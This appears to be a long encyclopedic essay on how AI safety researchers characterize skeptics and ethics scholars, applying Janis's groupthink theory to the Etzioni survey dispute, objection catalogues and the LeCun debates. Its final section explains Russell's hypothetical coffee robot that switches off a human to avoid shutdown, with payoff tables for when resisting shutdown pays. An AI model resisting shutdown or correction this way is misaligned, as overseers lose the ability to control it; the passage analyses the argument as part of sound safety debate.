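# How AI safety researchers characterize AI ethics scholars and machine learning skeptics

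## What Janis meant by stereotyping an out-group, and how to test for it

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale, and how people might prevent it. Many who write publicly about the subject believe the harm could extend to human extinction. Many other experts disagree. Some think the fear is mistaken or premature, and some think it draws attention away from harm that AI systems already cause. Since the mid-2010s the two camps have argued in essays, debates, social media posts and forum threads, describing each other sometimes fairly and sometimes with contempt.

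How a group describes its critics can be a clue to how well it is thinking. This idea owes much to the American psychologist Irving Janis, who in 1971 gave the name groupthink to a process by which capable people reach terrible decisions together. He treated a stereotyped view of opponents as one sign of it.

### Janis's theory and his examples

Janis began with the Bay of Pigs, the disastrous 1961 landing in Cuba by American-backed exiles. President Kennedy's advisers on the plan included some of the most gifted people in American public life, so stupidity could not explain the failure. In *Groupthink*, Janis blamed the way they behaved as a group. He defined groupthink as what happens when the members of a close-knit group want agreement so badly that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. Even when they have no fear of being punished for dissent, they hold back their doubts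 without quite meaning to, because they have absorbed the group's norms.

Janis listed stereotyping of opponents fourth among his eight symptoms of groupthink. In later versions of the theory, he grouped it under closed-mindedness with collective rationalization, the habit of explaining warnings away. Members may see the enemy's leaders as too evil to negotiate with, or as too weak or stupid to counter whatever the group tries, however risky the attempt.

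Kennedy's advisers made the mistake of holding Fidel Castro in contempt. They wrongly believed that obsolete B-26 bombers could wipe out his air force in one surprise attack, that his army was too weak to stop a small brigade of exiles from holding a beachhead, and that he was not clever enough to put down uprisings in support of the landing. Janis concedes that faulty intelligence deserves much of the blame, but he faults the advisers because none of them questioned the CIA's planners about these beliefs.

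In his Vietnam example, by contrast, the harm came from treating a particular opponent as an example of a type, and from the closing of discussion that went with it. Nobody needed to think the enemy stupid. President Johnson's circle thought in slogans about a worldwide "Communist apparatus", a phrase of Secretary of State Dean Rusk's, and so overlooked how nationalist the North Vietnamese were and how hard their government was working to keep China from dominating it. Janis considered the domino theory the crudest stereotype. It held that if one country fell to communism, its neighbors would follow. Johnson once described the Reds getting from South Vietnam to Hawaii in a day and to San Francisco within a week or so. His inner circle held to the theory so firmly that an adviser with a subtler view could hardly get a hearing.

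Janis also thought that stereotypes of an out-group relieve stress in the people who hold them and feed their sense of moral righteousness and pride in a lofty mission. People who believe they are trying to prevent human extinction have a lofty mission and probably a fair amount of stress. This is a reason to look for stereotyping among them, though it isn't evidence that they do it.

### Tetlock's count of what leaders said

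Janis relied on his own judgment in reading documents. In 1979 the psychologist Philip Tetlock took a quantitative approach, using content analysis, which means coding passages of text by fixed rules and comparing the scores. He analyzed public statements by the main decision makers in five of Janis's foreign-policy crises. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues list the crises in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*. Janis had attributed three of them to groupthink (the invasion of North Korea, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam) and admired the handling of the other two (the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis). If Janis was right, the leaders in the first three should have talked about the issues more simplistically, praised their own side more and spoken worse of the enemy than the leaders in the other two.

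According to *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993), Tetlock's test supported two of the predictions. Leaders in the groupthink cases took a more simplistic view of policy and referred more positively to the United States and its allies. They did not make significantly more negative references to the Communist states, so the test did not support the prediction about stereotyping an out-group, which is the symptom that matters for quarrels about AI.

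Tetlock still thought that his results agreed well with Janis's case studies. He suspected that public statements might be a poor way to detect how leaders privately rate their opponents. Magenheim (1986), in *A Descriptive Study of the Groupthink Phenomenon*, quotes Tetlock's proposal to analyze verbatim records of group deliberations once governments declassified them. Another possible reading is that American leaders in the early Cold War spoke harshly of Communist governments in nearly every crisis, including the well-managed ones, so harsh statements would not distinguish good deliberation from bad.

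On either reading, a collection of rude remarks proves little. Tetlock could at least compare his three bad decisions with two good ones. Someone who collects only the unkind things AI safety people have said about their critics has no such comparison, and does not know whether there are more of them than the critics have said in return, or than a long academic dispute usually produces.

### Whether the symptoms come together

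Seeing one symptom would be stronger evidence of groupthink if the eight usually occurred together. Janis seems to have thought they did. In 1989 he wrote that to diagnose groupthink, an analyst had to find practically all of the symptoms, not just a few, along with the conditions that produce groupthink and the bad decision-making that follows from it.

There is little evidence that the characteristics of groupthink occur together as a package. Aldag and Fuller concluded that belief in the package rested on anecdote, casual observation and intuitive appeal. In 1989, Montanari and Moorhead made one of the few attempts to measure the symptoms, using factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping answers that rise and fall together. With a sample of 61, they reduced the eight symptoms to five and judged Janis's categories unstable. Three decades after his first review, Aldag (2022), in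 *Groupthink*, found no evidence that the characteristics "hang together" as a group. He cites a 2000 experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions on people playing roles in a decision exercise. The results supported two predictions and significantly contradicted seven.

The best evidence for Janis's theory again comes from Tetlock. In 1992 he and four colleagues used books and articles about ten historical cases to compare each case with idealized descriptions of good and bad group decision-making. Esser (1998) reports in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* that their analysis classified Janis's seven original cases as he had and found a strong link between the drive toward agreement and the symptoms as a set. It did not support Janis's belief that cohesiveness causes groupthink. The method also relies on accounts by writers who already knew how each decision had turned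 out.

Esser's review also warns that analysts who study the same events disagree about whether stereotyping was present. Bertram Raven studied the Watergate cover-up in 1974 and found six symptoms but no stereotypes. Janis analyzed it in 1982 and found seven, including stereotypes. Two analyses of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger drew mainly on the same presidential commission report. Moorhead and two colleagues found all eight symptoms, while Esser found five, not including stereotyping. An analyst guided only by a general impression of stereotyping can apparently find it or miss it in the same evidence.

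If a safety writer stereotyped a critic, that would be a fault in the writer's reasoning about that critic, but it would be weak evidence that the other seven symptoms of groupthink were present. Janis allowed that all in-groups may show one symptom or another from time to time without damaging their decisions.

### The argument in dispute, and the people who dispute it

The basic argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, is as follows. Several companies are trying to build AI systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work, and they may succeed. Such systems will probably pursue goals. Engineers shape those goals only indirectly, through training, so a system may end up with goals its makers did not intend. Staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping others from altering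 its goals would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would tend to do these things. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. An AI system with unintended goals would therefore have reason to resist correction, and if it were also more capable than the people trying to correct it, they might permanently lose control of it.

Safety writers are the researchers and commentators who publicly argue for some version of this view. They include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the blogger Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began warning of the danger in the 2000s. They disagree widely about how likely the catastrophe is, and some of their sharpest arguments are with one another.

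Skeptics reject different steps of the argument for AI risk. Capability skeptics doubt the first step. They think current methods, above all building ever larger language models, will not lead to general intelligence. The usual examples are the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of abstract reasoning for machines. Risk skeptics doubt the later steps. They say that a system could be very capable without seeking power, or that society would have time to keep it in check. They include Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology" and have since defended it in exchanges with the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is both a capability skeptic and a risk skeptic, and his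 exchanges with safety writers run from a 2019 debate to 2026.

AI ethics scholars, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, study present harms, including bias, surveillance, the exploitation of workers, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Many of them also reject the argument, but they often object most to the attention it gets. A person could share that objection and still think every step of the argument is possible.

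These positions do not always go together. Marcus doubts that language models will reach general intelligence, but he has pressed for strict regulation of AI. A safety writer who answers him as if he were LeCun makes a smaller version of the mistake that Johnson's advisers made about Hanoi.

### Four questions to put to a description

Four questions help show whether a remark about a critic fits Janis's symptom. Is the description accurate? Does it attribute the disagreement to the critic's motives or stupidity? Does it generalize to a whole group? Does it end the exchange?

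Accuracy comes first because a true negative description is not a stereotype. If Castro's air force had really been weak, a planner who said so would have been giving good advice. Likewise, a safety writer who says that a critic has misread an argument is not stereotyping if the critic's published words support the claim. The description counts toward the symptom when the critic's record contradicts it. It counts more heavily when a few minutes with that record would have shown the writer the error, because Janis's complaint against Kennedy's advisers was that they never asked.

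A description of a critic has to be judged on whether it is accurate about what the critic said and did. Janis knew how the Bay of Pigs had ended, but nobody knows yet whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so the test cannot assume that the skeptics are wrong about the risk. Aldag and Fuller point to evidence that people who know a decision failed will infer that the process behind it was bad. Not knowing the outcome is therefore a small advantage, since it cannot distort the judgment in either direction.

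Explaining a disagreement by the other side's motives or stupidity most closely matches Janis's wording, which describes enemies seen as evil or stupid. In the AI dispute, people usually say that a critic is protecting a salary, defending a reputation, or unable to follow the reasoning. Some of these claims can be true. A scientist who works for a company that sells AI does have an interest in keeping the public calm about it, and it is fair to say so. The remark becomes a symptom when it replaces a reply to the critic's argument, so a writer who mentions the salary and then spends three pages on the argument has not dismissed the critic.

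The charge that critics "haven't engaged with the arguments" is harder to classify. It can be a polite way of calling them stupid or lazy, but it is also a factual claim about what they have read and answered, which readers can check.

One sign of stereotyping is a sentence that generalizes from one person's error to a whole group. "Etzioni misread the survey" is a claim about one person, while "Skeptics never read the surveys" would need evidence from a good number of skeptics. It is evidence against stereotyping when a writer names individuals, separates the strong critics from the weak ones, or notices that capability skeptics and risk skeptics make different claims.

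Janis described a group that sees no point in talking to the other side because of what it believes that side to be. Evidence of this would be a writer declaring a critic not worth answering, or advising others to stop replying. Silence alone is not evidence, since an exchange can also end because of boredom, illness or the critic's own decision to stop answering. Continued replies, joint debates, co-written articles, concessions and changes of mind are evidence against stereotyping. A harsh and mistaken remark in the middle of a conversation that continues for another five years is rude and wrong, but it did not make talking seem pointless, as the domino theory did in Johnson's circle.

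A clear case of the symptom would therefore be a false description that blames bad motives or stupidity, applies to a whole class of people and closes the discussion. Most real cases will meet only some of these criteria. Falsehood and closing the discussion should then count most, because rudeness does less damage when a group describes its critics accurately and keeps talking to them.

There can also be evidence that a writer is not stereotyping an out-group. Among his remedies for groupthink, Janis advised groups facing a rival to spend substantial time, perhaps a whole session, studying the rival's warning signals and writing alternative scenarios of its intentions. He noted that the commanders at Pearl Harbor had made no attempt to see the situation from the Japanese point of view. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a stricter exercise, the ideological Turing test, which requires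 stating an opponent's view so well that its holders would accept the statement as their own. A safety writer who can do this for LeCun or Gebru does not show Janis's fourth symptom toward them, even if he sometimes speaks harshly of them.

### A forum is not a cabinet room

Janis limited his claims to small, cohesive decision-making groups in government, business and other fields. Aldag adds that Janis had in mind extremely stressful situations, such as war, and complains that people now apply "groupthink" to everything from the Salem witch trials to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Safety writers as a whole are not a small decision-making group like a president's inner circle. Many of them read and post on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. It has no agenda and no plan that its members must approve, and dissenters can publish there or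 elsewhere. Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, a textbook chapter, makes the general point that shared views in a wider community do not mainly involve group decisions and may be better explained by confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

Safety writers still have some things in common with the groups Janis studied. Turner and colleagues argued that people must see themselves as members of a group before they can develop the kind of cohesion Janis described, and their experiments produced cohesion largely by giving groups labels. They came to interpret groupthink as a collective effort to ward off unflattering views of the group. Forum readers can share a label and a wish to protect the group's image without ever meeting. Some safety writers also belong to small decision-making groups at AI companies, research institutes and charitable foundations.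 Janis's theory applies much more directly to those groups, but they mostly deliberate in private.

Outsiders can mostly examine only public writing, and its value as evidence varies widely. In a considered essay, the author has had time to check the critic's words, has signed the result and can expect the critic to read it, so a false or sweeping description there is strong evidence of what the author believes. The essay may still be politer than the author's private opinion, which was Tetlock's worry about public statements. A tweet may be harsher than the writer's considered opinion, since it may have been written quickly and in anger, with no room for qualification, and the writer might not defend it a day later. One contemptuous tweet should count for little, but the same sneer should count for more if a prominent writer posts it for years.

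An anonymous forum comment is weaker evidence still, because nobody can tell whether a safety researcher, a student or a troll wrote it. At most it is evidence about the forum, and only when other members approve of it or leave it unchallenged. But forum threads are dated, verbatim records of people in the same camp talking largely to one another. That makes them close to the records Tetlock was waiting for governments to declassify, except that everyone in the thread knows critics can read it.

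## Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey and the catalogues of skeptical objections

On September 20, 2016, MIT Technology Review published Oren Etzioni's article "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". It criticized Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the argument for existential risk from AI. Bostrom had cited surveys of AI researchers, and Etzioni answered with a survey of his own. Two safety writers replied in the same magazine six weeks later, and Etzioni apologized for part of what he had written. Other safety writers have catalogued what skeptics say and why they say it.

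### One question to 193 experts

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by a research group that collects forecasts about AI, the scholarly society AAAI sent the survey on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, people with a long record of significant work in the field. The survey's single question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 Fellows (41%) who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

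Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted the 67.5% as people who did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. He wrote in his subtitle that few of those "who should really know" saw it as one.

The survey question could not support the inference on its own. A Fellow who chose "more than 25 years" could have meant 26 years or 500, and could have expected the result to be wonderful or fatal. The 54 of 80 respondents who gave that answer could therefore have held any opinion about the danger. One of them was Stuart Russell, who was among the best-known scientists warning about AI.

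### Whether Etzioni addressed Bostrom's argument

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell criticized Etzioni's survey in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They noted that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked experts about the threat. More than half of the highly cited researchers who answered Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". The two surveys agreed on timing, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents also thought it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level AI. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could as easily have written that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

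They also chose which figures to report. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) gives averages from what looks like the same survey. On average, AI scientists assigned 40% to an "on balance good" outcome and 8% to an existential catastrophe. A writer could honestly report that most experts saw a substantial chance of a bad outcome, or that the average expert thought catastrophe unlikely. Etzioni's subtitle is hard to defend either way, because 8% is a high probability for the end of humanity.

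The most important charge for judging how safety writers treat critics is Dafoe and Russell's claim that Etzioni was "not even addressing" the reason for the book's influence. They attributed that influence to its explanation of why superintelligent AI could have arbitrarily bad consequences and why people should start work on the problem well in advance. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Etzioni's survey covered only timing, so it had no bearing on whether the consequences could be that bad. It does bear on the case for starting early, because someone who thinks nobody can foresee anything beyond 25 years has a reason, though a weak one, to think early preparation would be wasted. Etzioni also complained that gloomy predictions leave out AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to accusing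 engineers who study reactor meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity.

The charge was mostly accurate. Etzioni's response supports it, since he described the key point of his "brief article" as the need to assess statements about AI risk with data and did not claim to have answered Bostrom's reasoning. Dafoe and Russell also limited the charge to a single article and mentioned that Etzioni had acknowledged the long-term challenges elsewhere.

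They were less fair about his motives. They wrote that he attacked Bostrom personally "under the pretext of disputing his survey results", and that after designing a question with a predictable answer, he "springs his trap". Both phrases suggest deceit, but a careless question followed by an overconfident reading would explain the article just as well. Still, these remarks accompany a detailed reply.

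The complaint about a personal attack was justified, because Etzioni had quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. In a response that the magazine printed below the reply, Etzioni wrote that he should not have used the quotation. He had apologized to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted. Etzioni then listed three points of agreement: scientists should avoid personal attacks, they should judge claims about AI risk by data, and the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. The second point does not address the objection that his data did not measure opinions about risk. He ended by saying that he and his critics still differed on many details of the arguments and that time would tell. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research center at Oxford, called his response "constructive" in its notice of the exchange.

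### How far apart the two sides were

Some of the quarrel came from journalists who treated whether AI experts were worried as a yes-or-no question. Scott Alexander objected to this in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a post on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He complained that reporters kept quoting the same few skeptics, and he listed eminent researchers who took superintelligence seriously. The list is looser than its title suggests, because researchers could qualify by making strong statements about either extreme risk or a near-term "singularity", meaning a point at which machines begin to improve themselves beyond human control. It therefore includes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's heirs.

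After the list, Alexander said that skeptics kept arguing that human-level AI was nowhere near, with no obvious path to it, and that calls to ban AI research were idiotic. He agreed with both points and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. Bostrom, for example, expected human-level AI later than the scientists he surveyed did. Alexander then summarized the skeptics' and believers' positions in nearly identical sentences. Both said that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban research, but they put these points in opposite order. As evidence, he quoted Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom the press often presented as a skeptic, saying that even a small chance of such scenarios made it worth investing time and effort.

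Etzioni's views fit this description better than his headline does. He told Inverse, an online magazine, that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but that it was neither urgent nor imminent. In 1994 he co-wrote a paper on how to keep software agents from doing harm.

Alexander thought the real disagreement was about speed. If AI went from human level to far beyond it very quickly, which safety writers call a hard takeoff, nobody would have time to prepare after the danger became visible. He saw less evidence than he would like that most AI researchers with opinions understood this possibility. This is a mild form of the charge that skeptics don't engage with safety arguments, and his support for it was thin, since he cited only one expert, who had said that smart computers "won't create their own goals".

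Etzioni wrote about AI risk for MIT Technology Review again in 2020. He proposed watching for "canaries", signs that general AI was approaching, such as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test. Once these signs appeared, he argued, people would still have ample time to design off switches and decide what AI must not do. He considered preparing for a very improbable catastrophe just because it would be terrible to be a case of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should govern one's conduct.

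One reader who took the risk seriously posted notes on the article to an online forum, making a fair attempt to state an opponent's view. The reader summarized Etzioni's main points, objecting briefly to some, and then noted that he seemed to agree with the people he was criticizing that superintelligence would be very dangerous if nobody prepared and would follow soon after human-level AI. Some of this agreement was a guess about what Etzioni would say if he expected AI sooner. The reader remarked that Pascal's Wager was outside Etzioni's expertise, but admitted to not knowing where to draw the line between risks worth preparing for and risks too unlikely to matter. Another reader thought Etzioni had still not really answered the case for preparing decades ahead.

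Criticism of him on safety writers' forums was harsher. In the LessWrong thread *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, about a different article of his, a commenter decided that he must be suffering from motivated cognition and refused to believe that a smart person could reach his conclusion without an enormous blind spot. This attributes a disagreement to a defect in the person who disagrees, which is the pattern the second of the four questions is meant to identify. But it is one forum comment, and in the same thread one person pointed out the 1994 paper and another asked whether there was good reason to think Etzioni was wrong.

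### What the catalogues list

A catalogue of skeptics' objections leaves more room for stereotyping than a reply to one article, where the writer has to address what its author said. The cataloguer chooses which objections to include, how strongly to state them and what to call them.

Russell wrote the best-known catalogue of objections, a chapter on the AI debate in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He sorts the objections of technical audiences into three kinds. Some people deny that the problem is real. Others accept that it is real but say nobody should work on it, because it is unsolvable, because other things matter more, or because it is better not to mention it. A third group proposes an instant solution, such as putting the AI in a box or merging with it. Russell grants that some denials are substantial and that some quick solutions come close to identifying the real problem.

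Russell's magazine version of the chapter, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), opens with the weakest skeptical arguments, such as that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Russell attributes these to "well-known AI researchers" without naming any, so a reader cannot check whether anyone meant them seriously. He attributes stronger arguments by name, usually with a quotation. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, which has not protected them from us. Andrew Ng had compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that a better comparison is a plan to move everyone to Mars with no thought for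 what they would breathe. He calls Kelly "remarkably perceptive" and disputes particular claims by Etzioni, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Yann LeCun.

Russell is less careful in his summary, where he writes that skeptics "have not even tried to explain" why superintelligent AI will never be developed. This is false as a description of the group, because some had tried, though their arguments may be bad. A bibliography by Roman Yampolskiy, another safety writer, lists Theodore Modis's 2012 chapter "Why the singularity cannot happen" and other work on the supposed limits of self-improving machines.

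Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, attempted the fullest list of skeptical objections in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He sorts more than thirty objections into six groups, each with a short reply. Severin Field later reused his categories in a survey of AI experts.

| Group | One objection in it | Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Superintelligence is centuries away | Safety methods may take even longer to develop |
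| Technical | People can always turn a misbehaving AI off | Computer viruses are far less capable, and people cannot simply turn those off |
| AI safety | Nobody can do safety research before superintelligent AI exists | Researchers have already published a good deal of it |
| Ethical | Smarter machines will be kinder | Intelligence does not imply benevolence |
| Biased | Most AI researchers are not worried | This misstates their views, and facts do not depend on a vote |
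| Miscellaneous | Regulation will prevent the problem | Laws against hacking and spam have worked badly |

The breadth helps readers, and Yampolskiy quotes some objections directly, including a long one from LeCun. His replies are only a few sentences each, and he acknowledges that he did not go deeply into them. The fifth group is a problem because its name prejudges the objections in it. "Most AI researchers are not worried" is essentially what Etzioni argued in 2016. It is a claim about opinions that a good survey could test, and someone could make it without being biased.

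Yampolskiy responds poorly to Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer who gave his points joking names such as "Einstein's Cat" and "Slavic Pessimism" in a 2016 talk against Bostrom's argument. Yampolskiy says that such arguments are too weak to describe and that their names hint at their quality. He cites two replies by others, but judging an argument by its title is the kind of dismissal that safety writers complain about when skeptics do it to them.

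### Error, interest and denial

The catalogues also include explanations of why skeptics are wrong, and Russell's article gives one at length. In a 2016 report, the AI100 project, a long-running study of AI's future, wrote that "no race of superhuman robots" was on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell took this to mean that serious AI researchers now thought human-level AI impossible. He noted that they offered no evidence, and he suspected that their main reason was tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against attack. But the report's sentence begins "Unlike in the movies", so it may refer only to film robots. A few paragraphs later, Russell rightly objected to Etzioni's suggestion that fear of the unknown drives people who warn about AI. Russell's own guess about tribalism is the same sort of explanation, though he labeled it a suspicion.

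Yampolskiy goes much further, calling skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings" and then sorting them into types. Some are outsiders with no training in the subject, and some are experts in AI but not in AI safety. Others are professional doubters, have not read the literature, or have met only weak versions of the arguments. The last type has a conflict of interest, because a career in AI depends on nobody restricting AI. None of the types covers a person who has the relevant knowledge, has read the best arguments and rejects them for reasons. He writes that it is "difficult for a sharp mind" to study the best literature and remain unconvinced.

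That sentence comes closer to Janis's fourth symptom than anything else in these texts, because it attributes all disagreement to ignorance or dullness. It is also inaccurate, and Yampolskiy had reason to know it. A 2015 paper by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel answered Bostrom in detail and concluded that superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic. Yampolskiy cites that paper, and he had co-written a 2017 paper that analyzed some of its ideas as a case of expert disagreement.

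Yampolskiy's types of skeptic also leave almost nobody whose doubts could count. In the comments under his 2015 post, Alexander had objected to skeptics who did the same to people warning about AI, distrusting AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant. Anyone who says both, he wrote, has "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Yampolskiy is more lenient with his own side. He recommends citing Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates when introducing people to AI risk, though neither was an AI safety researcher.

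Two years later, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reorganized the material in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorting objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", with headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". This classification assumes that every objection is a mistake. They write in the introduction that they will implicitly reveal critics' motivations, and later that they cannot in good faith say whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive. The second position is better. They also include Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, because he put the chance that things go well by default at about 90% and expected a gradual takeoff. People in the field have to argue with estimates like Shah's to learn how large the risk is, and classifying his as mistaken thinking does not help them do that.

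Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was more careful. His *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) separates statements that are already clearly false from statements that may turn out to be false. His example of the first kind is Pinker's remark that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build artificial general intelligence and the concept was "barely coherent". Baum cites a survey that found 45 such projects, one of them at Pinker's own university, Harvard, but allows that Pinker may not have known of any. On open questions, he says that one side must be misinformed but nobody yet knows which, and he applies this to believers as well. For example, Bostrom thinks a dangerous AI could trick its testers into believing it safe, while Goertzel thinks testers would catch it before it became that clever, and Baum leaves the matter open.

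He does discuss skeptics' motives, suggesting that AI researchers may want to protect their funding and self-respect after earlier periods of hype and collapse. He quotes one, Peter Bentley, who openly fears another collapse, but says that a reader can only infer motives from such text. He is harsher about prominent people who will not change their minds, and suggests damaging their reputations with a message such as "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI". He warns that this could ruin relationships and make the critic look hostile to free speech. The message is about one person who had said something false, so it isn't a stereotype, but it would hardly encourage Pinker to reply.

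### The comparison with tobacco and climate

Dafoe and Russell use climate change only to make a point about timing. If experts should ignore any danger more than 25 years away, they say, then they should also ignore the worst effects of warming. The comparison requires only that a distant harm can deserve early work, so a skeptic could accept it without conceding anything about AI.

Yampolskiy's argument relies more on its comparison. He adapts a definition of climate denial to define AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". He recalls that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and that oil companies rejected concerns about warming "despite knowing better". The comparison assumes that the experts largely agree, that the doubters know or could easily learn that they are wrong, and that money explains their doubt.

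Yampolskiy's paper contradicts its own assumption of a consensus on AI risk. He attributes the consensus to the AI safety community, which consists of people who chose the field because they were worried, but he also says that AI safety grew up outside universities because most mainstream AI researchers were skeptical. He adds that a majority can be wrong. That is true, but it means that doubting a consensus doesn't make someone a denier. Baum, who borrows heavily from research on climate misinformation, says there is "rather little consensus" about superintelligence. The basic physics of warming is simple, and scientists can already measure the warming, whereas nobody has a superintelligent system to study. Yampolskiy partly concedes this. He says "skepticism" is the reasonable word for doubts about future systems and reserves "pure denialism" for people who deny the risks of existing ones.

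He does not keep to the distinction. Right after describing deniers, he gives as an example a 2009 AAAI panel that was skeptical of an "intelligence explosion" and of large-scale loss of control. Yet Horvitz, who co-wrote the panel's report, and David McAllester, who chaired its session on long-term control, both thought the subject worth some work. Alexander lists McAllester among the researchers who take the danger seriously.

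Little evidence supports the second assumption. Alexander quotes Russell as saying that senior researchers who had never voiced concern in public were privately coming to think the issue serious. This is one man's report about unnamed colleagues, and it describes them keeping quiet, whereas tobacco executives spread claims they knew to be false.

Believers in AI risk, like skeptics, can have a financial interest in the debate. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) argues that stories about superintelligence are deliberately used for political ends, and that governments in the United States, Britain and Europe have turned their attention to speculative future systems. Yampolskiy admits that he would benefit professionally if AI safety flourished, so if such an interest discredits the skeptics' arguments, it discredits his as well.

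Baum examined the tobacco parallel in a second 2018 paper, which asked whether anyone was promoting doubt about superintelligence for purposes other than understanding it. He found hints, including remarks by technology executives and by academics worried about their field's reputation, but nothing like the campaigns for cigarettes or fossil fuels. Most of the skeptics he discussed had no apparent ties to industry. He thought companies might one day fund such doubt, but might equally voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible. He wrote that skeptics mostly did not attack the people who worried about AI. His exception was Etzioni's article with its Trump comparison, though he noted that Etzioni had apologized, unlike the fiercest campaigners on other issues.

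## Yann LeCun, from the 2019 debate to 2026

Yann LeCun and the safety writers have been arguing since at least 2017, often rudely, whereas Oren Etzioni and his critics mostly stopped after one round of articles. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He led AI research at Facebook, later Meta, until he left to start a company. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could be catastrophic. People who agree with them have often wondered why LeCun doesn't, and have variously looked for the reason in his arguments, his character or his salary.

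### The coffee robot

In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an essay in Scientific American called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people overestimate the threat of accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate others. They said evolution gave that drive to some animals, but nobody has to build it into a machine. When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, Russell, Bengio and several others argued with him in the comments. A reader later published a transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

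Elliot Olds, an early commenter, explained instrumental convergence and said he had never seen LeCun address it. Russell then illustrated the argument with a robot in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that collects rewards as it moves between situations through its own choices and chance. The robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it gets there, and it has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot's best policy will include pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off, even if nobody gives it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

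To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1% chance that the human switches off the robot on the way. If the robot ignores the human, it gets the coffee 99 times in 100, for an average score of 0.99. If it presses the button, it always gets the coffee and scores 1. Pressing the button carries no penalty in Russell's example, so even a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown would make it worthwhile.

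Suppose pressing the button carries a penalty. The robot then scores higher by pressing it only if the penalty is smaller than the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of the task. Much of what LeCun and Zador said in reply can be read as a claim about this penalty.

Zador thought attacking people would be risky for a robot, because they would retaliate or build "protector robots" to stop it. He added that a robot powerful enough not to worry about this would have other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

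LeCun gave five answers. He said the robot's instinct for self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards, and "rather incompetent" to leave out a way to add new safeguards if it misbehaved. He argued that even a brilliant machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a person can be killed by a virus. Finally, he said a second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

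A safeguard in LeCun's sense can be a penalty for harming people. The table shows how the scores change under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Score if the robot leaves the human alone | Score if it acts to prevent shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the button is free, as in Russell's example | 0.99 | 1 |
| Retaliation stops the robot 30% of the time, in the spirit of Zador's objection | 0.99 | 0.70 |
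| Designers set a 10-point penalty for harming a human | 0.99 | −9 |
| Same penalty, but the robot locks the human out of the room | 0.99 | 1 |
| Same penalty for harm, but the task is worth 10,000 points | 9,900 | 9,990 |

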